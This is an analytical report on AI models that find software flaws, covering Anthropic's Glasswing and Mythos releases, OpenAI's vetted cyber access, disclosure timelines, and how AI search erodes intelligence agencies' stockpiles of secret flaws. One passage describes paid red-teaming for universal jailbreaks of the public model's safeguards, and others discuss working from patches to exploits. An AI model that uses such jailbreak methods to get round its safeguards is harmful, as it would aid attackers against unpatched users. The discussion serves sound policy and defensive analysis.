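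Several of these partners make the phones, browsers, servers and firewalls that intelligence agencies break into. A company that runs Mythos Preview on its own code can start work on a patch without telling anyone outside the company. At first, confidentiality agreements limited what partners could publish about their findings. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic loosened the agreements about a month after the launch. Tech Brew quotes an Anthropic spokeswoman as saying that the partners themselves had asked for the agreements.

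### How Anthropic reports the flaws it finds

Anthropic itself also uses its models to search open-source software for possible flaws. It divides many of these among six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report. The report goes privately to the project's maintainers, the people who look after the code.

Some findings go to maintainers without this outside check, occasionally because the maintainers prefer that. During earlier work on Firefox, Anthropic had three researchers confirm a flaw before reporting it to Mozilla with a proposed patch. By then, its model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and a Mozilla researcher encouraged the team to send everything in bulk.

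For flaws that Anthropic reports before the end of 2026, the normal deadline for publication is 90 days, and Carlini and colleagues allowed up to 45 more. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish the most serious flaws after 30 days and the rest after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. The target is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, so users have time to install the fix.

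While a flaw is still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash of its description. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a document but nobody can turn back into the text. Once Anthropic publishes the description, outsiders can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the document when it published the hash. Until then, the hash proves little, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the hashed file could be empty.

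Anthropic has not always kept to its timetable. Around June, the security company VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had not published ten findings by the 90-day deadline. Patching is also slow. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629.

Anthropic's published procedure does not include telling any government body about a flaw before telling the software's maker. If the maker does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to report the flaw to an outside coordinator. The policy does not name the coordinator, so it could be a government body, but the maker would already have the report. Anthropic can delay publication for a "compelling security-related reason", but that exception does not apply to telling the maker.

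The policy does not bind a partner or government customer that uses the same model to find a flaw. It also cannot rule out an informal conversation with an official. OpenAI also reports flaws privately first, but by default sets no deadline for publishing them.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI released its main models to everyone with safeguards, which it loosened for vetted users through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model tuned for defensive work that refused fewer security requests.

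A month later, OpenAI offered a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted people responsible for securing critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said the model was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview.

The versions differ mostly in which requests they refuse. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. A defender might need one to check that a patch works, but an attacker could use it on sites that have not installed the patch. With the ordinary GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system flags the request and directs the user to the vetting programme. OpenAI says approved defenders get fewer such refusals, although it still restricts requests that could cause real harm.

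OpenAI later let security companies in its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program build this access into products for their customers (Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026)).

### One model, two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by launching two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When they detected a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. Mythos 5 ran without the cybersecurity safeguards. Days later, a US government order forced Anthropic to suspend both versions. Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations only after the government approved this on 26 June.

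In August, Anthropic added a way to use the model indirectly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from a user who can steer the model. A security product can run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a patch or an alert, so the customer has no way to ask the model for an exploit.

In October, Anthropic set up three levels of vetted access, which it describes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). They resemble the levels OpenAI had offered since May, but include an extra one for the most sensitive systems.

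| Type of work | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General use and ordinary coding | GPT-5.5 | Public Claude models |
| Defence, such as analysing malware and confirming flaws | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Defense Access |
| Break-in tests with the owner's permission | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Red Team Access |
| Permitted break-in tests of systems such as power grids | No separate level | Specialized Access |

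Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users per organisation, and existing Glasswing members move to it. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, government teams that test defences can apply for Red Team Access, but someone with authority over the target system must approve each test in advance. Those terms would bar a spy agency from breaking into a foreign ministry's firewall, although an agency might negotiate a separate contract.

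In November, Anthropic again released two versions of one underlying model, a safeguarded one for everyone and another for approved organisations (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Many hacking questions to the public version still go to Opus 4.8 (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*).

### Do the stated reasons fit what Anthropic did?

Anthropic chose which abilities to restrict based on its concern about attackers. Fable offers the public nearly everything the underlying model can do, except in areas such as hacking and biology where Anthropic expects serious misuse. OpenAI similarly blocked demonstration exploits for ordinary users.

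The second reason was that Carlini and colleagues wanted to give defenders a head start on securing important systems before similar models became widely available. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. OpenAI seems to have needed only one month, though it also restricted its most permissive version. The head start helped, but in October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

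The state of its safeguards best explains when Anthropic released a public version, but the timing complicates this explanation. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. A week later, it launched Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Technical progress in seven days is unlikely to explain the change. Anthropic may have been finishing its tests, or it may have lowered its standard for precision. It had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones it launched sometimes blocked harmless requests. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

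Outside testing provided some evidence that the safeguards were strong. Anthropic had paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards, and they had not found one in more than 1,000 hours. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepted that it could probably never prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them.

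### Marketing, cost and exaggeration

ITPro mentions a suspicion that Anthropic's caution was at least partly marketing. A model too dangerous to sell is good publicity for its developer, and restricted release can also be good business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes restricted release as a way for AI companies to control their models while still making money from them. It also lets them decide which security firms get the best tools. The speed with which Anthropic changed course gives the suspicion some support, since Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) counted less than three months between the original warning and a public version. Against this, the public version has safeguards, and Anthropic gave up sales to most customers in the meantime.

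Cost may have been one reason Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April. The model cost two and a half times as much to use as Fable 5 did in June, and a shortage of computing power would have been another reason to limit access. Capacity did affect the launch of Fable 5, which Anthropic planned to remove from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks. But Anthropic planned to keep selling Fable 5 to anyone who paid by usage, and it could have sold Mythos Preview the same way. Cost also cannot explain the later restrictions, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model at the same price, and only Mythos 5.2 requires vetting.

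The charge of exaggeration was harder to settle at first. More than 99 percent of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so it would not describe them, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. They had outside contractors check 198 of the model's reports, and the contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94 percent of them to be real. Anthropic was paying for this work, and the figure includes real flaws that maintainers may never think are worth fixing, but it is strong evidence that the model was not mostly producing false alarms.

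A better objection is that the restriction came too late to keep bug-finding AI away from attackers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, raised the possibility that the real risks already existed. Carlini and colleagues' results partly support this. They had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, but the public models could rarely write the exploits. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore did more to slow attacks than to stop outsiders from finding flaws, including flaws that agencies were keeping secret.

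### What officials knew before the launch

On the day it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. It did not name the agencies, say when the talks began or describe what anyone had asked for. OpenAI also consulted national security leaders in federal and state government, according to a company statement quoted by Enterprise AI World. Officials therefore could have raised concerns about the software flaws that agencies keep secret, but neither company mentioned such a concern in its statement. Anthropic's talks may have been partly about how the government could use Mythos, since the NSA reportedly uses it.

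Anthropic's choice of partners is evidence against a hidden aim of protecting the flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret. A company with that aim would be unlikely to give its best bug-finding model to Apple, Google and Microsoft first and help pay for their searches. But a hidden motive would not appear in a press release, and the restricted release still let far fewer people use the model than a public release would have.

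The government's role has also grown since April. By June, Anthropic was planning to add Mythos users "in consultation with the US government", and the government now helps it review every application for Specialized Access. US officials can therefore influence who gets the least restricted version, whatever their reasons.

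## How fast do secret flaws lose their value once AI searches for them?

Nobody outside government can give a current figure for how fast secret flaws lose their value. Before AI models could search code well, the best studies suggested that other people independently found about 6 to 22 percent of flaws each year, depending on the software and on how the researchers counted. AI has probably raised that rate for browsers, operating systems and other products whose makers had early access to the strongest models. But the new evidence is about how many flaws those makers find and publish, and nobody has shown how many of those flaws an agency already held.

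### Two measurements from before AI

Agencies do not publish lists of the flaws they hold, so researchers have had to study substitutes. The closest substitute is probably the set of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 analyzed in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017). The records came from a private group of exploit developers, called BUSBY in the study to protect its identity. BUSBY had supplied exploits to governments, according to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*.

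For each exploit, Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone outside the group had since made the underlying flaw public. From the 127 exploits with good enough dates, they estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after BUSBY found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of mistake, the operating system nor the openness of the source code predicted which flaws would last, though the sample may have been too small to show real differences. Flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

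Ablon and Bogart also calculated how much of a stockpile becomes public in a year. If an owner checked the stockpile every twelve months and removed the flaws that had become public, the owner would remove 5.76 percent in the median year. This is the source of the often-quoted 5.7 percent.

That figure is probably too low as a guide to the long run. To estimate the average life, Ablon and Bogart assumed that a flaw faces the same risk of discovery every year. An average life of 6.9 years would then mean a yearly loss of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5 percent, more than twice the earlier figure. The two figures can differ this much because the yearly losses varied a lot, and a median ignores how bad the worst years were. The yearly count also used a larger set of exploits, including some whose status was unknown.

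The other study, Harvard's *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), used the bug records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had separately reported it to the maker. The first version, in July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 percent within a year, as Naked Security reported at the time.

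A revised version corrected this in October. Some of the apparent duplicates in Chrome were the same bug reported twice by Google's automated testing system or by one person. The revised version covers about 2,600 flaws and puts the overall rate at 12.7 percent, with 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws. So 20 percent is close to the rate for Android, which had the most rediscovery, and well above the average.

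### Why the two studies disagree

The corrected Harvard figure is close to the 13.5 percent implied by RAND's average life, but the gap between 5.76 and 12.7 percent remains. Most of that gap probably comes from what each team counted. Specialists had already turned BUSBY's flaws into exploits, mostly in closed products such as Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues looked at reports on open-source software, where companies pay rewards and many people search the same code. They included only flaws that the software's makers rated as serious, but some of these would still have been easy to find or useless to a spy.

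Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting software flaws, suggest that people rediscover harder-to-find flaws less often. People had rediscovered 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws in its records, compared with 28.1 percent in the next tier down. The rate for an agency's flaws may be even lower if they are harder to find than those in the top tier.

The Harvard method also had a bias in the other direction. People have little reason to report a flaw that is already public, so Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only in the short period before the flaw became public. They thought their rates were underestimates.

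Neither team could measure how often a hostile service quietly finds the same flaw, which is what a review board would most like to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND counted flaws that became public. A flaw that a rival service found and kept secret would not appear in either team's records. The July version of the Harvard paper did suggest that rediscovery of American-held flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days that defenders catch in use each year. The revised version dropped the exercise behind this claim because there is no public evidence of how government-held flaws differ from others.

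Someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked, and the software's maker had patched it. That is 20 percent, but Herr and colleagues warned against relying on such a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Logan Brown, who ran the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence, told Motherboard that in his experience the average exploit lasted closer to one year, and none lasted more than three. If the risk were constant, an average life of one year would mean losing 63 percent of a stockpile every year. Brown may have been counting exploits that stopped working after an ordinary product update, which would make this loss rate higher than the rate of rediscovery alone.

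### How a stockpile shrinks

These rates look closer together than they are because their effects compound. If an agency holds N flaws and others find a share r of them each year, then N(1 − r)^t remain after t years. Here is what happens to 100 held flaws if the agency finds no new ones:

| Yearly rate r | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
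| 5.7% (RAND's median year) | 94 | 84 | 75 | 11.8 years |
| 12.7% (Harvard, revised) | 87 | 67 | 51 | 5.1 years |
| 20% (top of Harvard's first range) | 80 | 51 | 33 | 3.1 years |
| 60% (invented, for illustration) | 40 | 6 | 1 | 9 months |

If 5.7 percent of secret flaws lose their value each year, an agency with 100 of them can treat its stockpile as a long-term asset and replace about six flaws a year. If that rate rose to 60 percent, the agency would have to replace 60 a year to keep its stockpile the same size, and an exploit that takes a year to build would often be useless before anyone used it.

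Exploit chains lose value faster than single flaws. A chain of three flaws works only while all three remain secret, so its chance of surviving one year is (1 − r)^3. That is 84 percent at the lowest rate in the table, 51 percent at a rate of 20 percent and 6 percent at a rate of 60 percent. A modest rise in r would therefore reduce the value of phone exploits, which usually need chains, much more than the value of exploits for a simple firewall.

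The formula's most important omission is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose half of the 100 flaws are easy to find and disappear at 60 percent a year, while the other half are obscure and disappear at 5 percent. The stockpile would lose 32.5 percent of its flaws in the first year. Applying that rate every year, as the formula does, would leave 31 flaws after three years, but 46 would actually remain, nearly all of them obscure. A stockpile can therefore shrink quickly at first and then much more slowly.

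The rate may also change over time. When a company first runs a strong model over its old code, it may find flaws in weeks that people had missed for decades. Later searches will probably find fewer until someone releases a better model. Agencies would then lose flaws in bursts, and r in the year of a big release would poorly predict r in the following year.

The formula does not distinguish between a flaw found by the software's maker and one found by a hostile intelligence service. The agency eventually loses a flaw that the maker finds, but it can keep using one that a hostile service finds, though Americans are then in danger from it. The formula also leaves out flaws that an agency loses through theft or because a target notices the break-in.

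### When both sides search with the same model

At the time of the 2017 measurements, spies and bug hunters often worked differently, which Ablon and Bogart thought might explain the low rate they found. Public bug hunters often used fuzzing, which means feeding a program junk input until it crashes. Fuzzing tends to find different flaws than reading the code by hand does. Ablon and Bogart warned that several people could find the same flaw, even a deeply buried one, if they used the same techniques. Something like this was already happening with Chrome, where Google's automated fuzzing system and outside researchers found some of the same bugs.

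If an agency and a software maker use the same AI model, their searches may overlap much more. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, and the agency and the maker each find 100. If each found them at random, about ten would be on both lists. But if both use a model that can recognise only 150 of the flaws, each draws its 100 from the same 150, and about 67 will be on both lists. The agency then loses two thirds of its list instead of a tenth, even though the maker has found no more flaws than before.

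These numbers are invented, but they show why AI weakens a NOBUS ("nobody but us") judgement. An official could once argue that a rival was unlikely to find a flaw that had taken a rare specialist months to discover. That argument fails if an NSA analyst found the flaw with Claude Mythos, because Apple, Google and Microsoft have also used Mythos and can give it their complete source code. The argument still partly holds for a flaw that the agency found through unusual mathematics, or in a foreign military system that no company with a strong model can examine.

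An agency and a software maker that both search a product with AI are unlikely to find exactly the same flaws. The same model can search differently each time it runs, and results also depend on the instructions, the tools around the model and how much money the user spends. In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, a thousand runs produced a few dozen findings. An agency willing to spend far more on one product than its maker could still find flaws the maker missed.

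There is little direct evidence on how often AI users find the same flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings nearly five months after Project Glasswing launched. Of about 2,700 entries, Anthropic had marked only two as duplicates. But software makers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, at a time when the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws in total. If the 18 were among those 202, someone else had found about one in eleven of the fixed flaws first.

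That is a high figure for a delay of at most a few months, though a maker may have removed some of the flaws by accident while changing other code. Garrity expects more of these collisions as unreported findings age. But the ledger compares Anthropic with everyone else, so it cannot show how much the findings of two users of the same model would overlap. Measuring that would require giving two separate teams the same model and program and comparing their lists.

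### What Anthropic and its partners found and fixed

The number of flaws found in 2026 is far higher than in any of the older studies. In the first month or so of Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model (Anthropic's May update).

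Anthropic's own search of open-source software gives a longer record. The figures for 22 May and 2 November show how discovery has outrun repair:

| Anthropic's open-source search | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
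| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still unpatched tripled. The models had produced more than 30,000 other candidate flaws that nobody had yet reported. Anthropic says human checking limits the pace.

Some of those candidates will turn out to be false or trivial. Garrity compared severity ratings for the same flaws and found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3 percent that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports and confirmed one vulnerability. The counts of patched flaws in the ledger and Anthropic's dashboard also differed, with 202 in one and 421 in the other. Schneier found something "fishy" in the early data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without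 giving details.

These objections justify discounting the headline totals, perhaps heavily. They matter little for the flaws an agency holds, because it would mostly hold real, serious ones, and outside firms had confirmed thousands of real flaws by November. The totals don't show how many of these flaws an agency already knew about.

### Companies with early access, compared with others

The open-source figures also leave out most of the closed products that agencies want to break into. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) covers many of these, using public records of more than 176,000 vulnerabilities. Mosk compared 13 companies and organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from using it. He measured how each group's disclosures changed from the six months before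 the April launch to the six months after. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in bug hunting, should cancel out.

Disclosures by the companies with access rose by about 120 percent relative to those by the Chinese firms. Each company with access had published about 29 flaws a month before the launch, so the increase is roughly 36 more a month. Most of it seems to have come from new discoveries rather than old reports that the companies had held back. The number of flaws found by their own security teams rose from about four a month per company to 32, and the typical wait between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

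The kinds of flaw that increased are the kinds an agency would want to keep. High-impact flaws rose by about 150 percent, and flaws that an attacker can use over a network without a password about doubled. Flaws present in an unusually large number of product versions, which tend to be old ones, rose by almost 80 percent. Missing permission checks and other subtle mistakes that no automatic test can confirm rose by about as much as flaws that make a program crash, even though a model can easily confirm a crash.

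The result depends heavily on the comparison group. Chinese firms are smaller on average, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what they can share abroad. Mosk found no sign that their disclosure habits changed around the launch, and a test with a made-up launch date a year earlier showed no effect. But when he compared the same 13 with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 percent and the statistical evidence was weaker. That comparison had to stop in May, before Anthropic gave more organisations access, so it also misses the months when disclosures were highest. The true effect of access could be anywhere in this range, or somewhat outside it.

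More surprisingly, the number of flaws that attackers exploited in these companies' products stayed at about six or seven a month for the whole group, counting those exploited within three months of publication. The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell, but mainly because the companies were publishing so many more.

In his abstract, Mosk writes that AI helped defenders fix flaws before attackers exploited them, but he is more careful in the body of the paper. If the companies had been fixing flaws before attackers could exploit them, the number of zero-day attacks should have dropped, but the study found no drop. There were only about four such attacks a month, so it could have missed even a large one. Attackers had also prepared most of those exploits before the launch.

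This is still the closest thing to a public test of what has happened to held flaws, because state spies are among those who use zero-days. If the companies had found nearly all the flaws that spies and criminals were holding, zero-day attacks would probably have become visibly rarer by September. But attacks could have stayed common if attackers rushed to use their flaws before they were fixed, or found replacements with AI. The result is therefore weak evidence against a sudden collapse in the value of held flaws, and it cannot rule out a serious decline.

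### The missing denominator

Converting the rise in disclosures into a value for r requires knowing how many flaws the software contains. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 companies. Suppose their products contain 100,000 flaws of the kinds people disclose, and that an agency's flaws are a random sample of them. The extra searching would remove about half a percent of the agency's flaws each month, or 5.5 percent a year. If the products contain only 10,000 such flaws, it would remove 44 percent a year.

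Experts disagreed about how common vulnerabilities are well before AI. Ablon and Bogart cite Schneier's view that they are plentiful and security expert Dan Geer's view that they are sparse enough for the US government to buy up the market. If Schneier is right, makers could fix thousands of flaws without fixing many that an agency holds. The results of 2026 seem to support his view, since better models keep finding serious flaws in code that people had checked for years. But an agency's flaws are not a random sample. If the agency also used a model, and its flaws are therefore the ones models find most easily, makers would be likely to find them even if many other flaws exist.

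In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI was changing both how fast people find flaws and which types they find. The change in pace also suggests a higher r, but neither change shows how often two people find the same flaw.

### Why a flaw can stay useful after someone finds it

An agency can still use a secret flaw after the software's maker learns of it, because patching takes time. The Zero Day Initiative, a large disclosure programme, reported flaws to the Glasswing companies shortly before those companies got access, and only 28 percent of those flaws had a fix within 90 days.

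Volunteer maintainers of open-source projects have had the hardest time keeping up with patches. By late May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic reported to them. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. They were also dealing with a flood of poor-quality, AI-generated reports from other people. An agency that held one of the unpatched flaws could have kept using it, though a growing number of people knew about it.

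Companies that repair their own code have coped better. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a publicly available model. Mosk found no sign that the Glasswing companies had become slower at fixing flaws reported by outsiders, and his figures rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. However, he could only see flaws that had already been fixed and published. These companies had found over 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, far more than they were publishing, so his data may miss a long backlog of unfixed flaws. Agencies probably lose the use of flaws in phones and browsers, which update themselves, much sooner than flaws in volunteer-run software built into other products.

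AI also makes known flaws easier to use. A patch shows an attacker which lines of code changed, and a model can work back from those lines to an exploit. An attacker may not even need the patch, since the developer Schneier quotes needed only a rough idea of the flaw. Simon Willison, another developer, said that open-source projects' usual practice of keeping a flaw quiet while they prepare a fix may no longer work. After the launch, the number of flaws with public exploit code in the Glasswing companies' products rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosed flaws.

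Targets' slowness to install patches partly makes up for an agency's loss of secrecy. Suppose the maker of a firewall patches a flaw that the NSA has been using against two foreign ministries. One ministry installs the patch within a week, which locks the NSA out. The other never updates its equipment, so the NSA can stay, but criminals and rival services can now get in too, and one of them may be clumsy enough to alert the ministry. The flaw loses value first against careful targets, which may be the ones the agency cares about most.

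New code also helps the agencies because it brings new flaws. Ablon and Bogart cite older estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines, and 10 to 100 times fewer after a thorough review. At those rates, a million new lines would contain between 30 and 2,000 bugs even after review, and some of them would be vulnerabilities. If programmers use AI to write much more code, and it is no cleaner than human code, the supply of new flaws will grow. The supply could instead shrink if companies have a strong model check everything before release.

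New flaws can replace lost ones, but someone has to find them and build new exploits. They don't make the old ones last longer, and rewriting software can even speed up the losses, because programmers sometimes remove a flaw without knowing it was there. Ablon and Bogart found several such cases in BUSBY's collection, where an exploit worked on old versions of a product but not on the latest.

### What is known about r now

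No published study gives a yearly rediscovery rate for the period since Mythos Preview, but a rough guess can assume that the chance of someone finding a held flaw rises in proportion to disclosures. Mosk's increases of 40 and 120 percent would then raise RAND's yearly rate from 5.7 percent to between 8 and 12 percent, and Harvard's from 12.7 percent to between 17 and 26 percent. At those rates, between 41 and 78 of every 100 flaws would go three years without being rediscovered. This estimate applies only to products whose makers had early access, and the RAND and Harvard figures were nearly a decade old when the models arrived.

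The guess is more likely to be too low than too high for flaws that an agency found with a widely used model, because the software maker's search would overlap with the agency's. It is also likely to be too low for high-impact flaws, since disclosures of those rose the most. It may be too high for flaws in obscure industrial equipment or foreign military systems, which few people with strong models are searching. The invented rate of 60 percent is possible for some products in the year their makers first search all their old code, but no public evidence shows that a whole stockpile has shrunk that fast.

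The US government could calculate the real value of r for its own held flaws from the review board's yearly reviews, which should show how many flaws became public or were patched since the previous review. Comparing the counts for 2025 and 2026 would show how much AI had changed r, but the government has published no such counts.

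## Do intelligence agencies gain or lose when cyber-capable models spread?

The answer depends on the agency and the time frame. For the next few years, a service such as the NSA, which employs its own hackers and reportedly uses Claude Mythos, can probably replace the flaws it loses. Police forces that buy ready-made exploits are more likely to lose out. In the longer run, even the NSA could suffer if useful flaws in widely used software become scarce. The cryptographer Matthew Green expects AI to cause such a shortage soon.

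### Green's argument

Green made his case in *Everything is about to "go dark"*, an August 2026 essay on his blog Cryptography Engineering. The quoted phrase was the name of an FBI initiative. In 2014 the bureau's director, James Comey, started a public debate about what companies could do, or be forced to do, to let investigators read encrypted messages. In 2010 Apple had begun encrypting iPhone storage with a key derived from the owner's passcode, and a year later it added end-to-end encrypted texts. By 2016, nearly a billion people were using WhatsApp, which encrypted their messages and calls by default.

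That year the FBI tried to make Apple open the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, and the dispute ended when an outside company offered to break into the phone. In Green's account, hacking then kept the conflict from escalating again for a decade. Agencies still asked for "exceptional access", a way in that a maker deliberately builds for the authorities, which critics call a backdoor. They asked less urgently because they could buy tools such as GrayKey, which unlocks phones, or Pegasus, which infects them remotely. Experts had warned that criminals and foreign spies would abuse backdoors too, but Green fears that these warnings mattered less than the supply of exploits, and that the market was "just pricing supply".

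He expects AI to end this arrangement in five steps:

1. AI helps defenders more than attackers in the long run. Anthropic has no monopoly on finding flaws, since OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot have shown similar abilities. Makers are now patching decades' worth of bugs and setting up AI to scan new code before a person handles it.
2. Useful flaws become scarce. Green accepts that nobody will find every bug, but he thinks major programs will probably "run out of remotely-exploitable bugs" within two years.
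3. Lawful hacking dries up. Police and intelligence agencies lose their way into well-maintained devices and software.
4. Governments put heavy pressure on companies to redesign their products with backdoors.
5. The backdoors do most of their damage at home. Other countries may stop using American software, so an American backdoor would mainly expose Americans to foreign spies.

Green has no remedy to offer and says so.

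### Will useful flaws run out?

The forecast that flaws will run out within two years is the weakest part of the argument. In a ProPublica report that Techdirt republished in August 2026, Renee Dudley and Doris Burke describe a recording of a Microsoft meeting in mid-May. A manager told engineers that Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. In April, it had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software.

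These figures support Green's first step, because every patch that customers install takes a flaw away from any agency that held it. They also show that SharePoint was far from running out of flaws, since one model found 231 serious bugs in a month in a product more than twenty years old. Later monthly counts would test Green's forecast better. A steep fall would suggest that the supply was shrinking, while a steady count would suggest that the bugs found in April were only a small share of it.

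Schneier agrees with Green about the direction of change. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), he writes that the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox "will never again be available to attackers". He expects finding and fixing flaws automatically to become a normal part of writing software, but he doesn't say when. He also expects a deluge of attacks that use newly found flaws.

It would also be hard to tell when a program had no flaws left. If a software maker searches its program with a model and finds no flaws, the program may have none, or the model may not be good enough to find them. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An agency with a better model, or more money to spend on running the same one, could keep finding flaws in a program its maker believed was safe.

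New code is another source of flaws. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that programs written quickly with AI are generally full of vulnerabilities, because the models write insecure code and many of their users don't understand security. He leaves open how much the models will improve. This objection is weaker for phones than for most other products. An agency that wants control of a whole phone usually needs flaws in the operating system, which Apple and Google change more cautiously than a start-up changes its app. But a badly written messaging app could still expose its users' messages, which may be all the agency wants.

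Green's forecast also covers fewer flaws than his conclusion requires. He predicts a shortage of flaws that someone can exploit remotely, but police who have seized a phone can attack it directly. GrayKey works that way, and so did the break-in that ended the FBI's dispute with Apple. In October 2026, Schneier's *Possible Vulnerability in Apple's Automatic Reboot* cited a 404 Media report that Magnet Forensics, the company behind GrayKey, was exploiting an iPhone flaw to get around a feature that puts the phone into a more secure state after 72 hours without use. Apple had been able to use Mythos since April, but this early access had not yet closed the route. One working method does not refute Green, since his two-year forecast had run for only two months.

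A weaker version of his argument is more convincing. Hacking could become too expensive for most police forces even if some flaws remain. Breaking into a phone usually requires chaining several flaws together, so Apple and Google can make an attack very expensive long before they have fixed everything. Advertised prices for an iPhone break-in more than tripled between 2016 and 2024, before Mythos existed. If they rose tenfold from there, the NSA could probably still pay, but a regional police force would depend on its vendor spreading the cost over enough customers.

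### Would a shortage bring back demands for backdoors?

Governments tried to limit encryption even while hacking still worked. The law article *End-to-End Encryption and "Going Dark"* (2026) describes three rounds of this dispute. The first was about American export controls on strong encryption, which were lifted in 1999. The second ran from about 2010 to 2015, as encryption of data in transit became widespread. The third is about end-to-end encryption, which governments around the world have proposed limiting and which some have limited by law.

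Much of the third round took place while exploits were on sale, so a supply of exploits does not reliably stop governments from demanding backdoors. Green partly allows for this by saying that the debate went quiet in the United States but got worse in Britain. The history makes his prediction of new demands more plausible, but it also makes his explanation less complete, because many officials already want this access. A shortage of exploits would give them a stronger argument for it.

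Governments can also respond by hacking more. The 16 August edition of the newsletter This Week in Security (2026) reported that the Trump administration would soon let vetted American companies carry out surveillance and destructive cyberattacks for the government. The targets would be criminal gangs and other non-state groups. Germany was seeking new hacking and sabotage powers for its spy agencies. These plans suggest that both governments expected hacking to keep working, although their officials may not have considered Green's forecast.

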